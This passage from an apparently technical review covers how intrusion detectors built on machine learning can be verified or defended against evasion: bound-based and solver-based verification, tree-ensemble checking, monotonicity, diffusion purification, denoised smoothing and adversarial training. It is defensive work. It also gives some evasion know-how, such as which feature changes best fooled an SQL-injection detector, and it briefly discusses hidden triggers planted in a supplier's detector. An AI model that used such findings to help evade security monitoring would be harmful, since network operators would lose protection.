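The score is h₁ − h₂, and the detector raises an alarm above 0.25. The workstation's session has p = 0.12 and d = 0.20, so h₁ = 0.44, h₂ = 0.04 and the score is 0.40. Suppose the intruder can change each feature by up to ε = 0.05, which is 50 packets and 10 seconds.

1. p lies between 0.07 and 0.17, and d between 0.15 and 0.25.
2. 2p + d lies between 0.29 and 0.59, and so does h₁.
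3. 2p − d lies between −0.11 and 0.19, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.19.
4. The score is therefore at least 0.29 − 0.19 = 0.10.

This bound is below the threshold, so the method can't prove that the alarm holds. The bound is too pessimistic because the smallest h₁ requires p = 0.07 and the largest h₂ requires p = 0.17, and no flow has both values of p. Interval bounds ignore such dependencies between values at every layer, so they tend to widen as a network gets deeper.

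### Linear bounds and case splitting

CROWN preserves some of these connections by bounding each neuron with a linear function instead of a fixed number. In this box 2p + d is always positive, so h₁ equals 2p + d exactly. The value 2p − d can have either sign, so h₂ has a bend at zero. A straight line joining the two ends of its range lies above the bend, which gives

h₂ ≤ 0.633(2p − d + 0.11).

Subtracting this from h₁ shows that the score is at least 0.733p + 1.633d − 0.070. The minimum of this bound over the box is 0.227, which is much closer but still too low.

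Branch and bound splits the problem at 2p − d = 0, where the slope of h₂ changes. If 2p − d is negative, h₂ is zero and the score is 2p + d, which is at least 0.29. Otherwise the score is (2p + d) − (2p − d) = 2d, which is at least 0.30. Both lower bounds exceed 0.25, so every input in the box raises the alarm.

| Method | Lowest score at ε = 0.05 | Largest ε it can certify | In physical units |
|---|---|---|---|
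| Interval bounds | 0.10 | 0.025 | 25 packets, 5 s |
| Linear bounds | 0.227 | 0.044 | 44 packets, 8.8 s |
| Case splitting | 0.29 | 0.063 | 63 packets, 12.7 s |

The last row is the detector's true radius for this flow. An intruder who could remove slightly more packets and time would evade it.

Each ReLU neuron whose input could be either positive or negative doubles the number of possible cases, so 20 such neurons can produce about a million. Verifiers avoid checking many of these cases by computing good bounds first. For example, β-CROWN combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound, and α-CROWN tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes of the lines. But no known method is fast on every network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists this kind of verification as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by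 running the network once, but proving that none exists may take time that grows exponentially with the network's size.

Marabou, a solver-based verifier, combines the network's equations with the permitted changes and the unwanted verdict, then searches for an input that satisfies them all. If no such counterexample exists, the detector keeps its verdict under every permitted change. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program recomputes CROWN-type bounds after every split and uses them to narrow the search. Marabou came second overall in the 2023 international verification competition, and first among tools that ran without a graphics processor.

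Marabou can also record a proof for every case it examined, which a separate checker confirms. This could help a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier's verifier, although proof recording doesn't yet work with some of Marabou's features, such as parallel solving. A checked proof also wouldn't remove the risk, described earlier, that the installed detector rounds numbers differently from the model in the proof.

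### Run times on Kitsune and CADE

Wang and colleagues ran three bound-based methods alongside BARS on the same graphics processor. CROWN-IBP, the fastest, combines interval and linear bounds. Each cell gives the total time and the mean certified L2 radius.

| Method | Kitsune, Mirai data | Kitsune, SSDP flood data | CADE, benign flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 194 s, 0.281 | 132 s, 0.514 | 59 s, 0.0080 |
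| α-CROWN | 14,122 s, 0.300 | 10,251 s, 0.563 | 5,792 s, 0.0085 |
| β-CROWN | 10,055 s, 0.290 | 7,362 s, 0.551 | 1,480 s, 0.0085 |
| Plain smoothing | 13 s, 0.195 | 14 s, 0.782 | 5 s, 0.0088 |

The Kitsune times are for 1,000 packets. Wang and colleagues ran each bound-based method at 100 perturbation sizes to draw a complete curve, so these methods would be faster for an operator who needs to check only one perturbation size. A single size would take β-CROWN about 0.1 seconds per packet on average and CROWN-IBP about 2 milliseconds, compared with 13 milliseconds for smoothing. A binary search for the radius would need only about seven runs.

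The radii don't show which method is tighter, because smoothing certifies a different classifier from the one the other methods analyze. That is why smoothing can have a larger radius than β-CROWN on the SSDP data. On Kitsune, α-CROWN's mean radii are larger than β-CROWN's. A complete search would find the true radius, which no sound method can exceed, so β-CROWN must have stopped before its search was complete, unless the two methods received different packets.

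Wang and colleagues did not test a separate limit for each feature, because trying every combination of 100 limits for each of d features would take 100^d runs. An operator who has already set each feature's limit based on the attack's practical constraints would need only one run per flow.

None of the three methods worked on ACID, whose neurons use the sine function, because no suitable linear bounds for sine were available. Marabou is similarly limited because its refinement procedure supports only piecewise-linear functions, sigmoid and tanh. Engineers can avoid the problem by choosing ReLU when they design the detector, but an operator who has already bought a detector like ACID may have to rely on smoothing.

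### Decision trees as sets of boxes

Decision trees are common in intrusion detection and simpler to verify than neural networks. Each node compares one feature with a threshold, so a tree divides the possible inputs into boxes and gives the same output everywhere within a box. To verify one tree, a program only needs to find the boxes that the intruder's permitted changes can reach and check their outputs. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, and a boosted ensemble such as XGBoost adds them, so the program also has to work out which combinations of boxes can occur together.

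Suppose a detector adds the outputs of two trees and raises an alarm when the total is positive. One tree returns 0.8 for sessions under 45 seconds and −0.2 for longer ones. The other returns −0.3 for sessions under 35 seconds and 0.5 for longer ones. The intruder can change the workstation's 40-second session to anything from 30 to 50 seconds. The trees' lowest outputs add up to −0.5, but they can't occur together because no session is both under 35 seconds and over 45. Splitting the range at the two thresholds gives totals of 0.5, 1.3 and 0.3, so the detector raises an alarm for every session length the intruder can choose.

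The number of boxes can still become very large. If ten thresholds in each of five features fall inside the permitted range, they divide it into 11⁵, or about 161,000, boxes. A smaller budget reduces this number because fewer thresholds fall inside the range.

VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) checks a region of inputs without listing every case. *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2024) explains that VoTE starts with the whole region and calculates a cautious estimate of the possible verdicts. If only the correct verdict is possible, the region needs no further checking. If the correct verdict is impossible, VoTE has found a counterexample region. If the estimate includes both correct and incorrect verdicts, VoTE splits the region and checks each part.

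Another approach translates the trees into a mixed-integer linear program, which uses 0 or 1 to represent the result of each threshold test. A solver can then find the smallest change that evades the detector. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that this can take up to an hour for one input. The solver can minimise any linear objective, so it can treat changes that are easy for the attacker differently from hard ones.

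Training also takes into account how hard each feature is to change. An engineer rates the difficulty of raising and of lowering each feature, and these ratings define a box of allowed changes that can extend further in one direction than the other. At the pumping station, the box might allow ten minutes of extra delay but hardly any reduction in packets. When the training program considers a threshold, it treats every example near enough to cross it as moving to whichever side does more damage.

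On malicious links posted to Twitter, the cost of evasion was 10.6 times as high for the best of 19 models trained this way as for an ordinary model. Larger boxes generally reduced accuracy and did not always improve robustness, so the ratings needed tuning. The training doesn't produce a certificate, so an operator would still have to verify the finished trees on labelled attacks.

### Counterexample regions in Iceman

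Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani use VoTE in Iceman, a prototype that flags flows an intruder has probably altered. They modified VoTE to continue after its first counterexample and collect every region near the training and validation flows where a small change reverses a correct verdict. Iceman stores the ranges of feature values in these regions. For each new flow, it adds up the importance weights of the features whose values fall within these ranges and uses a threshold on the total to classify the flow as suspicious or not.

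Staff then see a suspicious "benign" verdict flagged as a likely evasion with top priority, and a suspicious "attack" verdict flagged as a likely false alarm with lower priority.

The tests used two datasets from ordinary and Internet-connected devices and two from cars' internal networks. Each test mixed equal numbers of altered and unaltered flows.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Iceman accuracy | OC-Score accuracy | Time to build regions |
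|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS | 0.0001 | 100% | 50% | 33 min |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | 0.001 | 98% | 97% | 37 min |
| HCRL-Survival-Analysis | 0.00015 | 99% | 98% | 132 min |
| CIC-IoV-2024 | 0.005 | 100% | 56% | 155 min |

Iceman ran 5 to 115 times faster than OC-Score, which detects altered inputs by checking which tree leaves they reach. But the budgets are tiny. If a packet count ranges from 0 to 1,000, it can change by a tenth of a packet under the first dataset's budget and by one packet under the second's. The attacks also used the same budgets as the stored regions, and the attacker did not try to evade Iceman itself.

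Iceman does not provide a certificate, even though a formal verifier builds its regions. It stores a separate set of ranges for each feature, so a flow can match a range for every feature without lying inside any one counterexample region. The false-alarm figures are also hard to interpret. On CIC-IoT-2023, the reported number of false alarms fell from 11,520 to zero, but the detection test on the same dataset gave a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent.

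### Properties that hold for every input

A global property, unlike a certified radius, covers every possible input, including those unlike any in the test set. One example is that more failed logins never lower the suspicion score. Formally, a detector with score F is monotonic in feature j if F(x) ≤ F(x′) whenever xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other features are equal.

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) defines five such properties. The examples below apply them to the pumping station.

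| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a feature never lowers the score | Failed logins |
| Stability | Changing one feature to any value moves the score by at most a fixed amount | Session length alone has limited influence |
| High confidence | If the detector is very sure of an attack, changing an easily altered feature can't make the verdict benign | Keeping a session open doesn't hide an obvious attack |
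| Redundancy | Evading a confident verdict requires changes in several groups of features | The intruder must change both timing and packet sizes |
| Small neighbourhood | Small changes to all features have a limited effect on the score | Ordinary network delays don't cause large jumps |

The first four set no limit on how far a feature can move, so they can cover changes that a small radius leaves out, such as the very long session described earlier.

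Monotonicity also helps with live traffic, where the operator sees only the altered flow. If the intruder can only add to features in which the detector is monotonic, the altered flow scores at least as high as the original, so an attack that would have triggered an alarm before the change still does. The toy detector is monotonic in both features because its score is the smaller of 2p + d and 2d. Verifying it over a box therefore takes one calculation, at the corner with the fewest packets and the shortest duration.

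The condition that all other features stay equal causes the same difficulty as it did for smoothing. A detector might be monotonic in packet rate, but this gives no protection against an intruder who lowers the rate from 3 to 0.2 per second by stretching 120 packets from 40 seconds to ten minutes. Many traffic features also have no natural direction, since a long session isn't necessarily more suspicious than a short one. Monotonicity doesn't limit false alarms either, so an intruder can flood the staff with alarms by producing more failed logins.

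Chen and colleagues verify these properties on trees by representing two inputs at once and using a solver to search for a pair that violates a property. If the solver finds one, the training program adds a constraint that rules it out, retrains the model and checks again. The method is not guaranteed to find a suitable model, but it succeeded on all three datasets, which covered websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, Twitter spam accounts and spam links.

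A spam-account detector with all five properties caught 81.6 per cent of malicious accounts, compared with 87.0 per cent for ordinary XGBoost, and its false-alarm rate rose from 2.3 to 2.4 per cent. The cryptocurrency detector needed only four properties, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3 to 3.2 per cent. Such an increase would be a serious problem in intrusion detection, where most traffic is benign. Median training time ranged from 25 minutes to three days, whereas ordinary XGBoost took about a minute.

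Requiring only monotonicity reduces detection performance much less. XGBoost with monotonic constraints detected 86.7 per cent of spam accounts at a false-alarm rate of 2.7 per cent. It detected 99.4 per cent of spam links at a false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 99.0 and 1.5 per cent for ordinary XGBoost. For an operator who already uses boosted trees, monotonicity is probably the easiest formal guarantee to try, starting with features that have an obvious direction of effect, such as failed logins.

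### Verified specifications for network traffic

Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) applied global properties to traffic in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*. They believed they were the first to use deterministic neural-network verification on intrusion detectors, although *Verifying the robustness of machine learning based intrusion detection against adversarial perturbation* (2024) had appeared six months earlier.

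Their main detectors read the sizes, delays, flags and directions of a flow's first ten packets, together with the protocol and the time since the last flow between the same machines. Each specification defines a region of traffic and the verdict the detector must give there. For example, the detector must classify flows with the packet sizes of a standard network scan as malicious if they follow one another quickly. During training, a program searched these regions for flows that the detector misclassified and added them to the training data. Marabou then checked the finished network.

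The specifications improved detection on unfamiliar networks. A neural network trained on denial-of-service attacks from the 2017 dataset had an F1 score of 0.56 on the 2018 dataset without the specifications and 0.91 with them. It also recognised password guessing over SSH in the 2018 data, with a score of 0.89, although the only attacks in its training data were denial-of-service attacks.

Ordinary local robustness did not have this effect. Flood and colleagues trained a network to keep its classification unchanged within ε = 0.1 of each training flow and verified that it did, but its F1 score on the new data was only 0.58. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports a similar result from tests rather than proofs. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, XGBoost's detection rate under the worst attack of up to ε = 0.2 was 59.5 percentage points higher than its average detection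 rate on attack families missing from its training data. The gap was 23.5 points for a random forest. A large radius around known attacks is therefore not good evidence that a detector will catch new ones.

The guarantees depend on how much traffic the specifications describe. The verified specifications covered 83 per cent of denial-of-service flows in the test data and 57 per cent of SSH password-guessing flows. Allowing every combination of packet directions for ten packets would have required 1,024 checks, so the researchers kept only four common combinations. Some specifications also needed more than 40 rounds of manual correction, often because the verifier had found an impossible flow.

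If an expert can define a region this precisely, it could also be written as an ordinary signature, so the proof adds little by itself. The main benefit is that training on the region improves detection outside it. This would be harder to achieve at the pumping station, where an intruder's command to stop a pump may look the same as an operator's.

Flood and colleagues also used the verifier to search for ways to evade a detector for SQL injection, an attack that sends commands to a database through a web form. The simulated attacker could only delay packets, pad them or turn on flags. Delay worked best by far, padding needed much larger changes, and turning on flags alone never worked. The search took about 12 hours per flow on a laptop. An operator could use results like these to decide which features to remove or constrain first.

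Verification time for one specification rose steeply with the size of the network.

| Parameters | Time |
|---|---|
| 43,776 | 41 s |
| 449,154 | 4 min |
| 963,330 | 17 min |
| 1,750,274 | 1 h 34 min |
| 2,842,882 | 5 h 28 min |

A global proof runs once per version of the detector, so verifying even the largest network here would be manageable if engineers retrained it monthly. The language-model detectors in the smoothing experiments have eight billion parameters, almost 3,000 times as many as that network.

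### Harder questions than robustness

Checking monotonicity is no harder in principle than checking robustness. Wurm shows that both are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and that a verifier built for one can decide the other after a suitable translation. These worst-case results don't predict the run time for a particular detector, but they are a reason to build monotonicity into the model's design, which makes the computationally intensive check unnecessary.

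Hidden triggers are harder to rule out than harmful changes to a single flow. A dishonest supplier could train a detector to label any flow with a certain combination of values benign. To find such a trigger, a verifier must check whether any combination works for all flows, whereas a robustness check only looks for a harmful change near one flow. Wurm proves that, when each trigger value comes from a finite list, this problem is one level above robustness in the polynomial hierarchy of computational difficulty. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most computer scientists consider unlikely, no method can always determine whether a trigger exists with a manageable number of robustness checks.

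Faults in the detector's stored parameters, such as bits flipped by radiation or an attacker, make verification harder still. The unknown parameters multiply the values passing through the network, so the constraints are no longer linear. Wurm shows that verification then becomes as hard as solving general systems of polynomial equations and inequalities, even if each parameter can vary only slightly and the network has no ReLUs. An operator concerned about such faults would do better to compare the installed file with a trusted copy than to seek a proof that covers every possible fault.

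## Diffusion-based purification and other defences tested by attack

Smoothing and exact verification produce proofs, but most other defences against evasion are supported only by tests in which researchers attack the defended detector and report how often it still classifies inputs correctly. One of these defences is purification, which passes each input through a generative model (a model that produces realistic data) to remove adversarial changes before classification. Purification leaves the detector unchanged, so an operator could put a purifier in front of a product that only the supplier can retrain.

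### Adding noise and removing it

Recent purifiers use diffusion models. Training adds Gaussian noise to real examples in many small steps, and a neural network learns to predict the noise at each step. The trained model can then generate new examples that resemble the training data by starting from pure noise and subtracting the predicted noise step by step.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which starts from a partly noisy input instead:

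1. Add the noise of the first t steps to the input.
2. Run the learned reverse process for t steps to remove the noise.
3. Classify the result.

If v is the total noise variance after t steps, step 1 turns the input x into

√(1 − v) · x + √v · z,

where z is standard Gaussian noise. The workstation's flow from the pumping station has a normalised packet count of 0.12, or 120 packets. With v = 0.025, step 1 shrinks this value by about 1 per cent and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.16, or about 160 packets. If an intruder had added 30 packets, the noise would hide most of the difference. The reverse process then moves the flow towards values that are common in the training data.

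The noise also hides real differences between attacks and routine traffic, so t can't be too large. The reverse process may also make attacks that are absent from the training data look like familiar traffic.

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems, but neither is a certificate. The first is that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and altered inputs closer together, which doesn't determine the verdict on any single flow. The second limits the L2 distance between the purified input and the clean original to the size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with t. For 41 features, v = 0.025 and 99.9 per cent confidence, one of these terms is about 2.1, while a change of 0.03 in every feature has an L2 length of 0.19. The theorem therefore allows the purified flow to be more than ten times as far from the original as the altered flow was.

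Experiments on images also suggest that purifiers rarely recover the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that they mostly weaken adversarial changes by smoothing them in a consistent direction. An attacker who can predict that direction may be able to compensate for it.

### Five attacks on purified traffic

In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024) tested the method on UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD. They knew of no earlier work on diffusion-based purification for intrusion detectors. Their detector is a neural network with five hidden layers that labels flows as benign or malicious. The purifier is a diffusion network with ten hidden layers of 960 neurons, trained on 1,000 noise steps.

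Their main attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every feature by ε in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. With ε = 0.03, the accuracies on UNSW-NB15 were as follows.

| Test flows | No purification | 44 steps of purification |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86% | 80% |
| Altered by FGSM | 2% | 78% |

Purification narrowed the accuracy gap between altered and unaltered flows to less than one percentage point after 90 steps, but accuracy on both was falling. By about 600 steps, the purified flows were too distorted to classify.

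The six-point loss of accuracy on unaltered flows would be a serious problem in operation. These accuracies combine benign and malicious flows, so they don't separate false alarms from missed attacks. But if accuracy on benign flows fell by the same amount, a network with a million flows a day would produce about 60,000 more false alarms a day. The detector's 14 per cent error rate before purification would already be far too high for most operators.

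Merzouk and colleagues then tried four other attacks. The table gives the best accuracy on altered flows after purification.

| Attack | Type of change | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Smallest change that crosses the decision boundary | 81.3% | 80.4% |
| JSMA | Changes to the most influential features | 80.2% | 79.8% |
| BIM | Many small FGSM steps | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| FGSM | One step in every feature | 77.9% | 78.4% |
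| Carlini and Wagner | Small L2 change found by optimisation | 73.9% | 75.8% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack was the hardest to purify. On UNSW-NB15, accuracy under this attack peaked after 17 steps, compared with about 45 for FGSM. The researchers used the altered test flows to choose the best number of steps for each attack. An operator would have to set one number in advance without knowing the attack, so accuracy in operation would probably be somewhat lower than in the table.

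Larger changes were also harder to remove. When FGSM's ε rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the best accuracy fell from 79.8 to 76.3 per cent on UNSW-NB15 and from 79.5 to 77.5 per cent on NSL-KDD, and purification needed more steps to reach it.

### The link between noise and ε

Merzouk and colleagues conclude that the best noise variance is close to ε. At ε = 0.03, the best variances with 1,000 noise steps were 0.0249 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.0333 on NSL-KDD. With 100 steps they were 0.0357 and 0.0121.

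The match is probably a coincidence. Variance is a squared quantity, so multiplying every feature by ten would multiply the equivalent variance by a hundred but the equivalent ε by only ten. The paper's highest accuracy on FGSM-altered UNSW-NB15 flows, 81 per cent, also doesn't fit. It came from a schedule that adds the same tiny amount of noise at each step, and it was reached after 43 steps, when the total variance was only about 0.0043, or one seventh of ε. The experiments better support the weaker claim that larger changes need more noise.

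An operator therefore has to find the right amount of noise by testing on its own traffic. The right amount also depends on how well the diffusion network removes noise. Networks with 2,048 neurons per layer reconstructed flows much more accurately than those with 512, but took longer to train and run.

### An attacker who doesn't know about the purifier

As Merzouk and colleagues describe the method, a program alters the flows to fool the classifier, and the purifier then processes them. The attacks don't take the purifier into account, so the 78 per cent measures performance against an intruder who knows the classifier completely but is unaware of the purifier or ignores it.

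The experiment is also pessimistic in letting the attacker change every feature. But an attacker with full knowledge of the defence would look for changes that survive purification, and none of the five attacks does this. Merzouk and colleagues cite an attack of this kind on image purifiers and leave adapting their defence to new attacks for future work. Two years later, the survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) still calls purification "a potential direction" for intrusion detectors.

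Testing a purifier on traffic this way should take fairly little compute. Merzouk's diffusion network has about 8 million weights and processes a short list of numbers, so computing how its output responds to a change in its input takes far less work than for an image purifier. Until someone runs such a test, the best available evidence comes from images.

### Adaptive attacks on image purifiers

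Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255 brightness levels. It classified 70.6 per cent of the attacked images correctly, 5.4 percentage points more than the best earlier defence that used a classifier of the same size and no extra training data. They tried to adapt the attack to the defence, and their evaluation was more demanding than most earlier ones.

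Other researchers then repeated the test with stronger adaptive attacks. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) and *ADBM* (2024) kept the same limit on the size of the change. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) used a different type of attack, AdvDiff. *TARO* (2026) used DiffBreak, which Kassis and colleagues designed in 2025 specifically for diffusion purifiers. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes.

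| Source of the result | Attack | DiffPure's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Up to 8/255 per pixel | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Up to 8/255 per pixel | 46.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | Up to 8/255 per pixel | 46.9% |
| *ADBM* | Up to 8/255 per pixel | 45.8% |
| *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* | AdvDiff | 21.6% |
| *TARO* | DiffBreak | 0.0% |

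The results from 2023 and 2024 agree closely, although the classifiers were not all the same. The tests had improved since 2022, and the purifier was no weaker. In their own tests, Lee and Kim measured accuracies of 81, 74, 64 and 47 per cent for DiffPure under four attack procedures with the same limit. The accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.6 per cent under a common approximate attack to 24.1 per cent under theirs. On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 40.9 to 28.1 per cent with one classifier, and by 10 to 13 percentage points with two others.

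The zero for DiffBreak comes from 64 images in each of three trials, and the size of its changes isn't directly comparable with the 8/255 limit. The result is still relevant to traffic, because an intruder doesn't have to respect such a limit. *TARO* proposes a new purifier that held up much better in the same test, but DiffPure's history is a reason to wait for attacks by other teams before relying on it.

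*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how easily a weak test can mislead. After its first attack, a diffusion purifier's accuracy was 69 per cent, higher than before the attack, so the attack had failed. A second attack reduced accuracy to 28.1 per cent on average, but took two days on two high-end graphics processors, each handling 16 images a day. The computing time needed for such attacks limits the size of most tests. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another purifier, reports robust accuracy on 512 images, as Nie and colleagues did. With a sample of that size, an accuracy near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way.

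Part of DiffPure's apparent strength came from randomness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6 to 39.9 per cent, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly. Randomness may protect the classifier, but it also makes the best attack harder to find. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the concern that robustness measured under these conditions may be illusory.

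### Purifiers for audio and text

Detecting fake speech resembles intrusion detection, because the attacker wants a malicious input to pass as genuine. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested two such detectors under adaptive attack, using a score that combines errors on clean and attacked audio, so lower is better. On one detector, DiffPure scored 18.3 per cent and the best simple transformation 15.8 per cent. On the other, DiffPure scored more than 25 per cent and a simple transformation 20.0 per cent. A purifier that applied diffusion selectively did better than DiffPure on both detectors, but better than the simple transformations on only one.

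Simple transformations don't reliably survive adaptive attacks either. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies attacks on images of pages that AI agents read. When JPEG compression was the defence, an attacker who knew about it reduced accuracy from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent.

Text purifiers are relevant to detectors that use language models. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* reports that no published adaptive attack had broken DiffuseDef or MaskPure, the two main diffusion-based purifiers for text. It also says that researchers have yet to attempt such an attack, though it would be a straightforward extension of the image attacks. The absence of a successful attack is therefore weak evidence that these purifiers are robust.

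### One purification run as one vote

Diffusion purification can yield a certificate because its first step adds Gaussian noise, as randomized smoothing does. The operator would treat the purifier and the classifier together as the base classifier f. Each purification run with new noise gives one vote, and after many runs the smoothing theorem converts the winning verdict's share of the votes into a certified radius. The reverse process can also be random, provided that it draws new random numbers for every run.

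This procedure, known as denoised smoothing, lets the operator claim a proven radius for the majority verdict, and that radius holds even if the intruder knows every detail of the purifier. A single purification run has no such guarantee, and its verdict may change if the detector receives the same flow again.

The purifier is used here to make the votes agree. If the diffusion network first removes most of the noise, a classifier trained only on clean flows may be right much more often.

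To apply the theorem, the operator needs the noise level σ in the original units. Step 1 of purification shrinks the input by √(1 − v) before adding noise of width √v, so dividing by the shrinkage gives

σ = √(v/(1 − v)).

In Merzouk's comparison of noise schedules, the best variance for UNSW-NB15 with 1,000 steps was 0.0249, at step 46, which corresponds to σ ≈ 0.16. Because of the sampling ceiling, 10,000 unanimous votes can certify a radius of at most 3.20σ, or about 0.51. A change of ε = 0.03 in each of k features has an L2 length of 0.03√k, which stays within 0.51 for up to about 290 features. The table repeats this calculation for fewer votes, at the usual error level of 0.001, and shows how many times the diffusion network has to run for each flow.

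| Votes | Largest possible radius | Most features covered at ε = 0.03 | Diffusion-network runs per flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.29 | 94 | 9,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 172 | 46,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 290 | 460,000 |

These figures are upper limits calculated from the noise level, not measurements of Merzouk's detector. The actual radius would be smaller for any flow whose votes are not unanimous. If 9,000 of 10,000 votes were for "malicious", the radius would be about 0.20, which is enough to cover ε = 0.03 on 42 features.

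For a detector with 41 features and ε = 0.03, a certificate needs a winning share of about 89 per cent. The published accuracies don't show how many flows would reach that level. After purification, about 80 per cent of verdicts on unaltered flows were correct, but the detector could be always right on four flows out of five, or right 80 per cent of the time on every flow. The share of flows with a correct certificate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 90 per cent. Measuring it would only require purifying each test flow repeatedly and counting the votes.

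The noise level that works best in attack tests may also be a poor choice for certification. With the constant schedule that reached 81 per cent accuracy, σ is only about 0.066. Ten thousand unanimous votes would certify a radius of at most 0.21, which covers a change of ε = 0.03 in each of about 49 features. An operator who wanted certificates would probably have to accept more noise, and lower accuracy, than the attack tests alone suggest.

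### The cost of denoised smoothing

Each vote at step 46 takes 46 runs of the diffusion network and one run of the detector. Certifying one flow with 10,000 votes therefore takes 460,000 diffusion runs and 10,000 detector runs. Merzouk's diffusion network is small, so this amounts to roughly 4 trillion multiplications. Certifying a million flows a day would take about 44 trillion multiplications a second, which a few high-end graphics processors could probably manage. The language-model detectors discussed earlier would need many more.

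Classifying a flow without certifying it needs far fewer votes, but 100 votes still take 4,600 runs of the diffusion model, 46 for each vote. The 46 steps must run one after another, but the votes can run in parallel. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use on images even when each input is purified only once. Merzouk and colleagues also regard the computation required as a main obstacle for detectors that process traffic as it passes.

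One-step denoising would need much less computation, and the theorem would still apply. The diffusion network predicts all the noise in the input at once and a program subtracts it, so 10,000 votes need only 10,000 diffusion runs. *TARO* reports that one-step denoising without voting scored 0.0 per cent under DiffBreak, as DiffPure did, so the protection would have to come from the certified vote. The single step may also remove noise from traffic less accurately than 46 small ones.

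Engineers who can retrain the detector can take the simpler option of training it on noisy flows. Li's experiments with TA-RS showed that this can greatly increase certified accuracy without a purifier. Denoised smoothing is more attractive when the operator can't alter the detector, as with a commercial product, but the operator still needs access to the detector's input features and permission to run it many times per flow.

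### Adversarial training and unfamiliar attacks

Adversarial training adds altered examples to the training data, usually creating new ones as the model changes. It does not slow detection, because it needs no extra neural network in operation. But it does slow training, and Merzouk and colleagues note that it protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

Nie and colleagues collected results on CIFAR-10 that show how narrow this protection can be. The StAdv attack shifts parts of an image slightly instead of changing their brightness.

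| Attack used in training | Accuracy under L-infinity attack | Accuracy under L2 attack | Accuracy under StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| L2 | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| StAdv | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |

Similarly, FlowMerge, the traffic attack described earlier, still worked after adversarial training on other attacks. A detector trained on small timing changes might fail when an intruder inserts dummy packets. Training on several kinds of change can help, but in the same comparison, the models designed to resist unfamiliar attacks reached no more than 50 per cent under any of the three.

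DiffPure seemed to solve this problem, with accuracies of 70, 71 and 55 per cent under the three attacks, but these figures predate the stronger adaptive tests. Under the 8/255 limit, its accuracy was first reported as 70.6 per cent but fell to 47 per cent in later tests. The best adversarially trained model of the same size had an accuracy of 65.2 per cent under the same limit. Adversarial training has therefore been more robust to known attacks, though only for the kind of change it was trained on.

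Neither defence provides a certificate by itself, but an adversarially trained network is an ordinary deterministic model, so a verifier can check it directly. An operator could use adversarial training to improve the detector and exact verification to measure how much of the improvement is provable.

### Choosing a more robust model

Some detectors may resist evasion better than others without any added defence. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million flows from Internet-connected devices in 12 traffic classes. The models were a random forest, a long short-term memory network (LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences) and what the paper calls a convolutional neural network (CNN). The table shows their accuracy on the full test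 set.

| Attack | CNN | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The random forest had the best accuracy on unaltered flows but lost 73 percentage points at the smallest budget. Raj and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, and they recommend CNN-based detectors for operational use. Their results support the conclusion better than the recommendation.

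The models faced different kinds of attack, so their results aren't directly comparable. The two neural networks faced attacks designed for them. A random forest has no gradients to follow, so the researchers attacked it by transfer, using flows altered to fool the CNN. Transfer attacks are usually weaker, which makes the forest's collapse even more surprising.

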